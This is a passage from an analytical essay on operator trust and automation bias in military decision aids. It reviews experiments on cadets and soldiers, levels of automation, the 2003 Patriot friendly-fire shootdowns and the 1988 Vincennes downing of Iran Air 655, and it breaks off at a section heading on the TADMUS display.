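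What the cadets heard about the adviser's testing made a difference. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether it was an AI or a human hardly mattered (6.5 against 6.1 percent). The civilians' rates barely moved with either. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 for civilians, so these figures evidently have a different base, and the comparisons between them matter more than their level.)

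Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, and officers certainly should ask how well an aid has been tested. But in the experiment, the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one. The cadets were responding to a statement about reliability, and a vendor's exaggerated claim might have had the same effect.

### Does military training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about making decisions in war, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

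The cadets were much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that many of them were guessing. Someone who is guessing has nothing to lose by taking a teammate's advice, while a cadet who can see that the wing tips don't match has a good reason to refuse it. The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against skill as the explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably did not remove all of its effect.

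The two groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were in everyday use. People who have caught a chatbot inventing a fact may be more suspicious of AI, with or without military training. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 partly explains the cadets' higher scores for AI background.

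The results for human advisers count against both the dates and AI education as explanations. Cadets changed their answer about half as often as civilians, both after advice from an AI (6.5 against 12.1 percent) and after advice from a human analyst (6.1 against 11.1 percent). They were less willing to change their minds whoever gave the advice. In the regression, a participant's AI background also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Greater skill and general training in making decisions both fit this pattern better than knowledge of AI does. The cadets might also have tried harder, because their own academy was running the survey and they expected to use such aids in their careers.

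The comparison is a good reason to test an aid on military users instead of the public, but it is weak evidence that an AI course would teach officers to resist bad advice. In a stronger test, the academy would randomly assign cadets to take the course before or after doing the task.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid to study decisions about approving strikes. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either the aid or human analysts. The researchers wanted to find out whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations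 and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its mistakes, as they explain in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, this information was three points of source data shown with each strike scenario in the second experiment.

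This is a large study of the right kind of people, and it is evidence against assuming that soldiers will defer to a machine because it is a machine. But it compared responses to the aid with responses to human officers, so it doesn't show how well participants told good recommendations from bad ones. If human officers' information is more reliable, preferring it is good judgement, not algorithm aversion. A person could also be slightly less willing to approve strikes recommended by the aid than those recommended by a human officer, and still approve far too many of both.

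According to the abstract, explanations made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully and reduced their aversion. A designer would want both effects for a wary unit with a sound aid, but source data should also make operators less willing to approve a recommendation when the data are weak. Closing the gap by getting people to accept more of the aid's recommendations would be a bad result if many of those were wrong. Before relying on source data as a remedy, a designer should test it with poor recommendations as well as good ones.

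### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

An aid may also have no influence. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested whether labels on a screen changed trainee officers' decisions to shoot. In 2024, 54 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part in a first round and 27 others in a second. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and could click a mouse to fire. A third of the clips in the full set had a correct label imitating an AI's output, a third had an incorrect one, and a third had none.

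The labels did not significantly affect trainees' accuracy, which was 78.6 percent with correct labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Trainees did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2 percent) than with correct ones (69.4 percent).

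The trainees could have used help with one of the harmless objects, an oddly shaped camera. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing, with an incorrect label, the researchers' model estimated a 94 percent chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle and a 32 percent chance if he held the camera. By that estimate, about two in three trainees would have shot the man with the camera. A correct label might prevent this mistake, but the model estimated a single effect of labels across the whole series of clips, so it can't show whether they helped with the camera.

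The study had too few participants to rule out a real effect either. In one series of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with an incorrect label and 70 percent with no label. That difference would be large in practice, but it was not statistically significant. The trainees felt that the labels mattered more when they couldn't see well. About half said that correct labels had not affected them in clear footage. For blurred footage, the most common answer was that correct labels had helped and incorrect ones had hurt.

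Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that trust is fragile, but half of the AI's labels were wrong. For a choice between a weapon and a harmless object, such an aid is no better than a coin toss, so users are right to ignore it. The aircraft experiments have the same weakness, because the AI's advice was also right only half the time. To test whether users reject good advice, a researcher has to give them an aid worth following. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use one that is right 80 percent of the time. The designer of a particular product could use that product's own error rate.

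### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers influence which aids a force adopts and how much their staffs rely on them, so their attitudes matter even if someone else operates the software. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each raised or lowered the average rating.

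Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust by 0.31 between the lowest number and the highest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. The officers trusted AI under shared human and machine control more than fully autonomous AI, by 0.09, and also more than manually operated AI. Whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did whether China or Russia had it too.

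Calibrated trust requires this response to precision. Some comments were less encouraging. One officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the future but wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that is close to the definition of algorithm aversion.

But none of these officers received advice from an aid, and stated trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point comparison, cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Lushenko recommends that policy on military AI reflect servicemembers' attitudes, which he expects to increase their trust. More trust would help if officers were refusing to use a good aid, but features that reassure them about a poor aid without improving its advice would make misplaced trust worse.

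### Why surveys and reports from operations disagree

Reports from Gaza describe heavy reliance on AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, which relays an investigation by +972 Magazine, says the Israeli military used AI to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input. The facts are in dispute. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on targets from one such aid, Lavender, were probably wrong.

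Both kinds of evidence can be partly right, because an officer may trust a human analyst more than an aid and still approve the aid's targets after barely checking them. *Black Box Warfare* measured how much officers trusted each source, and the reports describe how little checking took place before approval. Journalists tend to hear about the cases that troubled their sources, and seldom learn how many recommendations operators rejected. Researchers can count every decision, but their participants have agreed to be studied and may take more care than usual.

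Working conditions probably explain much of the rest. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, which included decisions about ten aircraft. An analyst who confirms one label a minute makes ten decisions in the first ten minutes and continues for the rest of the shift. Several of the Australian trainees complained that they felt no urgency, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Survey participants also have no quota of targets to meet, no commander waiting for an answer and no radio to monitor, so they don't face the competing demands on attention that lead to complacency.

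Long experience with a reliable aid can also make people check its output less, and these experiments couldn't reproduce this effect. The advisers in the aircraft experiments were wrong half the time. The Australian trainees could see the AI's mistakes on the screen, whereas an analyst in the field may never learn that it made one.

War also changes how people feel about the decision. The reader who summarised *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post notes that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre also describes the worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent failures if they can blame an aid for them. Surveys are poorly suited to measuring this effect because respondents won't be blamed for a hypothetical strike.

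Finally, operators may be following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a force's procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with operator bias. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. An officer who would reject a recommendation in a survey might approve it in war because a superior has already ruled that the aid's output is good enough. Better displays and more training would do little for that officer while the order is in force. A designer who finds operators approving everything should therefore first ask whether they trust the aid or are obeying a rule.

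A designer can include some of these pressures in a study of the intended users. At the start of a shift, users could give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. The same people could repeat this at the end of the shift, with a full queue and a deadline. If they reject good advice in the first hour but accept all advice in the tenth, a single measurement would lead the designer to choose a remedy that is wrong for part of the shift.

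## Dividing the work between operator and machine

When users trust an aid too much or too little, the most basic remedy is to change how much of the work it does. An operator whose aid only sorts sensor data still has to reach a conclusion, but if the aid fires unless someone stops it, the operator's only job is to intervene in time.

### Four functions, each with its own setting

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each function has its own *level of automation*, meaning how much of it the machine does. The paper uses a ten-point scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine ignores the person. At level 4 the machine suggests one option, at level 5 it carries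 out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

In air defence, all four functions take place within a few minutes. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's shipboard Aegis both track objects by radar and guide missiles to intercept them, and crews can set how much of this the software does. The table draws on the modes that *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists for the two systems.

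| Function | Task in one engagement | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Track the object and ask it to identify itself | Crew sends each query | System queries every track in an area |
| Analysing | Label it friend, unknown or hostile | Crew weighs speed, position and signals | System assigns the label |
| Choosing | Decide which track to engage | Crew sets priorities | System ranks the threats |
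| Acting | Launch | Crew must order the shot | System fires unless the crew halts it |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is in the right-hand column for every row except the last. The operator has to authorise the launch, but by then the software has labelled the object and ranked it as a threat, so an operator who accepts the label has little left to decide.

The main difference between semi-automatic and automatic mode is what happens when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire, and a real missile may get through. In automatic mode, it fires, possibly at a friendly aircraft. A crew that is distracted, confused or cut off from headquarters will often do nothing, so the designer has to decide which outcome is less bad.

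### Where wrong advice costs most

Crocoll and Coury compared two kinds of advice in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), an experiment on identifying aircraft. Some participants saw a decision aid's identification of the aircraft, some saw its recommendation on whether to engage, and some saw both. The kind of advice mattered little when the aid was right, but participants who had seen only the identification made better decisions than the others when it was wrong.

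Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to modern targeting, in which 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets. An information aid listed the possible pairings with the data for comparing them. Three other aids made recommendations. One ranked all the pairings, one offered a short list, and one named a single best choice. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. People were faster with reliable advice than without help. With the 80 percent aids, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came as any form of recommendation than when it came as information. With the 60 percent aids, errors hurt performance with both kinds, so limiting the aid to information reduced the harm from errors only when the aid was fairly reliable.

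An instruction from a machine can strongly influence its operator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, even though their cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

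In a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical work, including redirecting missiles in flight, Cummings argued that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they disregard contradictory information or never look for it. An operator with a recommendation can finish the task without reading the data, whereas one who receives only sorted data has to read it to reach an answer and may notice a contradiction while doing so.

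Jovchevski and colleagues split Cummings's definition of automation bias in two. In the *weak* form, people follow the aid without consulting available evidence. In the *strong* form, they see contradictory evidence and follow the aid anyway. Withholding the recommendation should help with the weak form, because it forces people to look at the evidence. It may not help an operator who believes the software is more reliable than the instruments, since that person may trust the software's sorting just as much.

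In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situational awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. The losses were most serious where automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. According to NASA slides that draw on this research, transparent displays, which let operators follow what the automation is doing, can reduce these problems.

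These results come mostly from simple laboratory tasks, and some specialists doubt that they apply to complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators of such systems behave. A Patriot crew works with rules of engagement, a headquarters and years of drill, none of which is present in a laboratory task with 18 volunteers. Most of the experiments also predate modern AI. Jovchevski and colleagues still treat specific recommendations as a factor that increases bias, but they base this on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. They also cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice from a clinical aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The study shows that bad recommendations from newer software are dangerous, but it does not show whether sorted information would have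 been safer.

Even if the laboratory pattern holds, a recommendation can improve decisions when the aid is accurate enough. Suppose that operators given only sorted information decide correctly in 90 percent of the cases the aid gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong, and that adding a recommendation changes these figures to 95 and 40 percent. If the aid's accuracy is *a*, the recommendation adds 0.05*a* to the share of correct decisions and subtracts 0.20(1 − *a*), so it helps overall when *a* is above 80 percent. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, *a* must be above about 97.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but a buyer can measure the real ones by running the same cases with and without the recommendation.

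### From Safeguard to Iraq

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the contractor adapted the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, and hesitation would have been fatal. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, recalls that early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and that the first guidance to crews was not to use it.

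The Army changed its mind about automatic engagement after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot crews were now defending against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. Slides on the system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one of Iraq's missile types and six to seven for another. The automatic mode seemed to work, and the Army's confidence in it grew. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that official guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

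In the invasion of Iraq the following year, Patriot worked as intended against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003. The events that led to the loss began before the aircraft took off.

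1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), a transponder that answers coded radio queries, and it appeared to work. At some point it failed, most likely because of a fault in its power supply. The inquiry learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches and had no sign of a problem.
2. The crew flew their mission over Iraq and turned back towards their base in Kuwait at the published speed and height. At about 18,000 feet the pilot began to descend.
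3. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its software compared the Tornado's flight path with criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, so they were very broad. The descending aircraft met them.
4. The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track and got no answer. Their equipment could send the encrypted query, but they had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
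5. The crew had few other ways to check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
6. They had about one minute to decide. The track met every criterion, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they did. The missile killed both airmen.

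If the crew had waited, the software would probably have relabelled the track as the Tornado's path changed. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", and it attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing communications and codes, and the planning of air routes.

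Its account also shows a weakness in the distinction between information and recommendation. The label "anti-radiation missile" is formally analysis, but it works as an instruction to fire for a crew that has a minute to decide and rules that permit self-defence against anything with that label. A designer who wants the machine only to sort information therefore has to consider the rules attached to each label as well as the wording on the screen.

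### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before firing again. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could select a target, but the launcher could not fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites Central Command's summary, which found that the matching reports had made the crews "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The crews treated one mistake, repeated by several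 sets of equipment, as independent confirmation.

Accounts of the next step differ. In the summary that the newspaper quotes, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. Hawley adds that there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

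The discrepancy matters to a designer. If the centre ordered the launch, people deliberately chose to fire based on false information, and they needed a better way to test the track. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. A command that meant "get ready" in one mode meant "shoot" in the other, and doubting the track would not have warned the officer of that. Hawley studied the shootdowns for the Army and gives the more detailed explanation, but he wrote it 14 years later.

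### Classification, mode and preparation

Both aircraft were lost through several faults at once, and each fault calls for a different repair.

In both cases the software made a classification error, mistaking an aircraft for one kind of missile and, on Hawley's account, radar interference for another. The Army had reason to expect such errors. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot mislabelling tracks. Developers had not fully fixed the problem in later software, and crews did not learn of it through their training or procedures. Some of the missing data should have come from other systems. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises.

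Better classification would have helped, but friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that even a very low error rate mattered. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. US batteries wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one in 20,500 flights but 18 percent of the batteries' 11 engagements. If the error rate per flight had been half as high, one engagement in ten would still have been against a friendly aircraft. When friends greatly outnumber enemies, a classifier can identify almost every friend correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports an enemy.

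Patriot's automatic mode made these errors harder to stop. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew could influence an engagement under way. For example, a crew could not let the system handle everything up to the launch for one doubtful track while leaving the others fully automatic. Keeping launchers on standby was an attempt to add such a point manually. It separated the crew's permission to fire from the software's choice, but the crew gave that permission through a routine command to ready the launchers.

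Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not solve the problem either. The restriction seems like a sensible compromise because ballistic missiles leave the least time to respond and look least like aircraft, but it depends on the software to classify each track correctly. A mislabelled track also gets the wrong level of automation.

Patriot crews had little training in doubting what they saw. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track all aircraft had atrophied. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The Army later added false alarms to its training.

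The mode alone can't explain what happened. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. An untrained crew in semi-automatic mode can therefore get the same result as the automatic mode, a few seconds later. But it would be unfair to call all of this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues define it as requiring evidence against the aid. The crew that fired on the Tornado received no transponder signal from it and couldn't see the wider air picture, so the label looked right given the information they had.

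The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. The "largely automatic" protocol would have suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the IFF system, and connecting the batteries to a shared air picture. Crews needed all three changes, because more authority without more information would not have helped them identify an aircraft.

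The immediate response in 2003 was much blunter. Hawley recounts that after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, but no more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

Giving people more of the decision can also fail. The Navy trained Aegis crews to rely more on their own judgement, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the system had tracked correctly. Friendly aircraft are also still at risk. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024; both crew members ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting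 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Choosing how far to automate

An aid should only sort information, not recommend a decision, when the operator has time to read it and probably knows something that isn't in the software's data. Most deliberate targeting fits this description. Software can put the images of a building in date order, mark what has changed and list every report that mentions it, while an analyst works out what the building is. This is slower than having the software recommend an answer, and a queue that grows faster than people can clear it is a warning sign. Operators who can't keep up tend to invent shortcuts, such as treating every red marker as hostile, and are then following a recommendation that nobody has designed or tested.

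Recommendations make sense when there are too many options to compare by hand and the aid's accuracy, in current conditions, is above the break-even point for the harm at stake. They suit tasks like matching aircraft to targets by fuel and distance, where a planner can check the result, but not deciding whether a target is legitimate. A designer can also limit recommendations to part of a decision, so that Maven, for instance, ranks the available weapons but doesn't recommend whether to strike. The use of recommendations has gone wrong if operators spend as long on easy cases as on hard ones, or if they can't name the evidence for a recommendation they have just approved. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of a problem by itself, because operators should rarely need to reject a good aid's recommendations.

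Letting the machine act unless someone vetoes it is right when waiting for approval would usually take too long and almost everything that meets the firing criteria is hostile. Hawley, despite his criticism, supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who insist on managing each shot would be overwhelmed. A veto is a safeguard only if the operator can notice the problem, understand it and stop the shot in the time available. A crew with three doubtful tracks to judge in one minute has 20 seconds for each, minus any time lost switching between them.

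Waiting to use a veto is also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootdowns, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If designers can't enable the crew to use the veto well in that minute, they should narrow the machine's authority, for example to one sector with no friendly air routes, instead of relying on the crew to be more attentive.

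The right level of automation can change within a day, as it did in Kuwait whenever friendly aircraft returned through airspace that batteries were defending against missiles. Some designers propose software that adjusts its own authority. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated a system that hands authority back to the operator as uncertainty rises, and found that the handover could be very abrupt. The crew would then get the hardest cases with little warning. A commander who instead schedules these shifts for when the flight plan changes gives the crew time to prepare.

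The crew must know which level of automation is in force, whoever sets it. An observer can test this by pausing an exercise and asking each operator what the system will do in the next minute if nobody touches it. If the answers differ, the crew isn't ready to use that mode. Workarounds are another warning sign, and commanders could see one in 2003. A unit that keeps its launchers on standby to make the automatic mode tolerable needs a setting that the designer has not provided.

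## Designing the display of the situation

Operators judge most situations from a screen, and the screen can mislead them even when all its data is correct. This happened on the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system. On 3 July 1988 it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported a descending fighter.

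### Seven minutes in the Gulf

Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared data tapes from the USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late and on a course towards the ship. Fighters and airliners shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

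The table gives Iranian local time and nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for all flights from Iran |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
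| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor reads a military code on a separate display and announces a possible F-14; a colleague tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
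| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude reach the captain |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, over 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

More than nine hours after the emergency, the ship was still giving the false account of an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

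### How correct data gave a false picture

The military code was probably a genuine reply from another aircraft. The identification supervisor read transponder replies on a separate display, which picked them up from a set distance from the ship. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection followed the airliner, but this distance stayed the same, so the display was still picking up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The main Aegis system never attached the code to Flight 655.

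Altitude was also hard to follow, because the four large screens that the senior officers watched could not show it live. They showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but to find its altitude an operator had to select the track and read a number on a small console display. That display did not show whether the number was rising, so anyone who wanted to know had to remember the previous value.

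The ship's radio warnings show how easily people lost track of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. On the military distress channel, the Vincennes gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000, all close to what Aegis was recording. But the operator responsible for that channel later testified that the aircraft had begun to descend between 25 and 20 miles out.

Most of the reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept calling out updates on the ship's internal voice circuit. Fogarty never fully explained these reports. He suggested that the coordinator might have called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display. Either mistake would have been easy to make, because at the start of the last minute the aircraft was 12 miles away and at 12,370 feet. A countdown of "twelve,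 eleven, ten" in miles could have sounded like thousands of feet.

The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on an adviser for the air picture. The adviser trusted the people who were reporting a descent and did not check his console, which showed the correct altitude. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

The large screen also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. The captain had seen airliners keep to the centreline, so he took the gap as a sign that the aircraft was not an airliner. If the screen had shown the corridor's full width, he could have seen that the aircraft was inside it.

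The changed track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first called the aircraft 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported it as 4131. Aegis correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. Fogarty found that the tracks had not been mixed up, because 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. This rules out one kind of computer error, but someone could still have asked for the old number. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its speed was about 380, though this may be a coincidence. The tapes did not record what the captain and his adviser selected on their consoles.

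### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Recent writers cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. CSET's report on automation bias also says that the system identified the aircraft as civilian.

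Fogarty's report doesn't support this. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately and recorded its code, but people applied both labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14". Crowe noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. In CSET's own comparison of air-defence systems, Aegis users assign identities themselves unless they activate a rule that does it for them. The automatic identification rule that Fogarty describes for that day applied to tracks flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed, and would have labelled them as assumed enemies. The crew therefore had no "airliner" label to reject, only a code that suggested a civilian flight but didn't prove it, since military aircraft could send the same kind of code.

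The claim is true in a weaker form, since the crew did disregard correct data. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. But the crew also gave too much weight to one machine reading, the stray military code. A designer who only tried to make operators trust machines more would not have addressed that mistake.

Medical experts who advised Fogarty put more weight on expectation under stress. They thought the military code convinced the coordinator that he was tracking an F-14, and that he then unconsciously distorted later information to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew of the Sides, who were 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, give this explanation some support, because two of them recognised a commercial flight. Their captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would pass his ship at a distance and was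 not emitting military radar signals. However, his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that early leaks from the inquiry also blamed the sailors rather than the equipment.

Crowe excused the crew and endorsed the machine's performance, but after seeing a reconstruction he recommended improving the display. He wanted the large screen to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and he wanted crucial information separated from the rest so that officers did not have to look back and forth. These changes are compatible with the explanation based on stress, because frightened people are more likely to misread or misremember a number, and a display that does not show whether altitude is rising or falling gives them more opportunity to do so.

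A better display might not have saved the flight. Crowe thought the altitude reports were probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The captain also had less than a minute to make the final decision. A trend arrow would have given him one fewer false reason to fire, but he would still have had several others.

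### The TADMUS display

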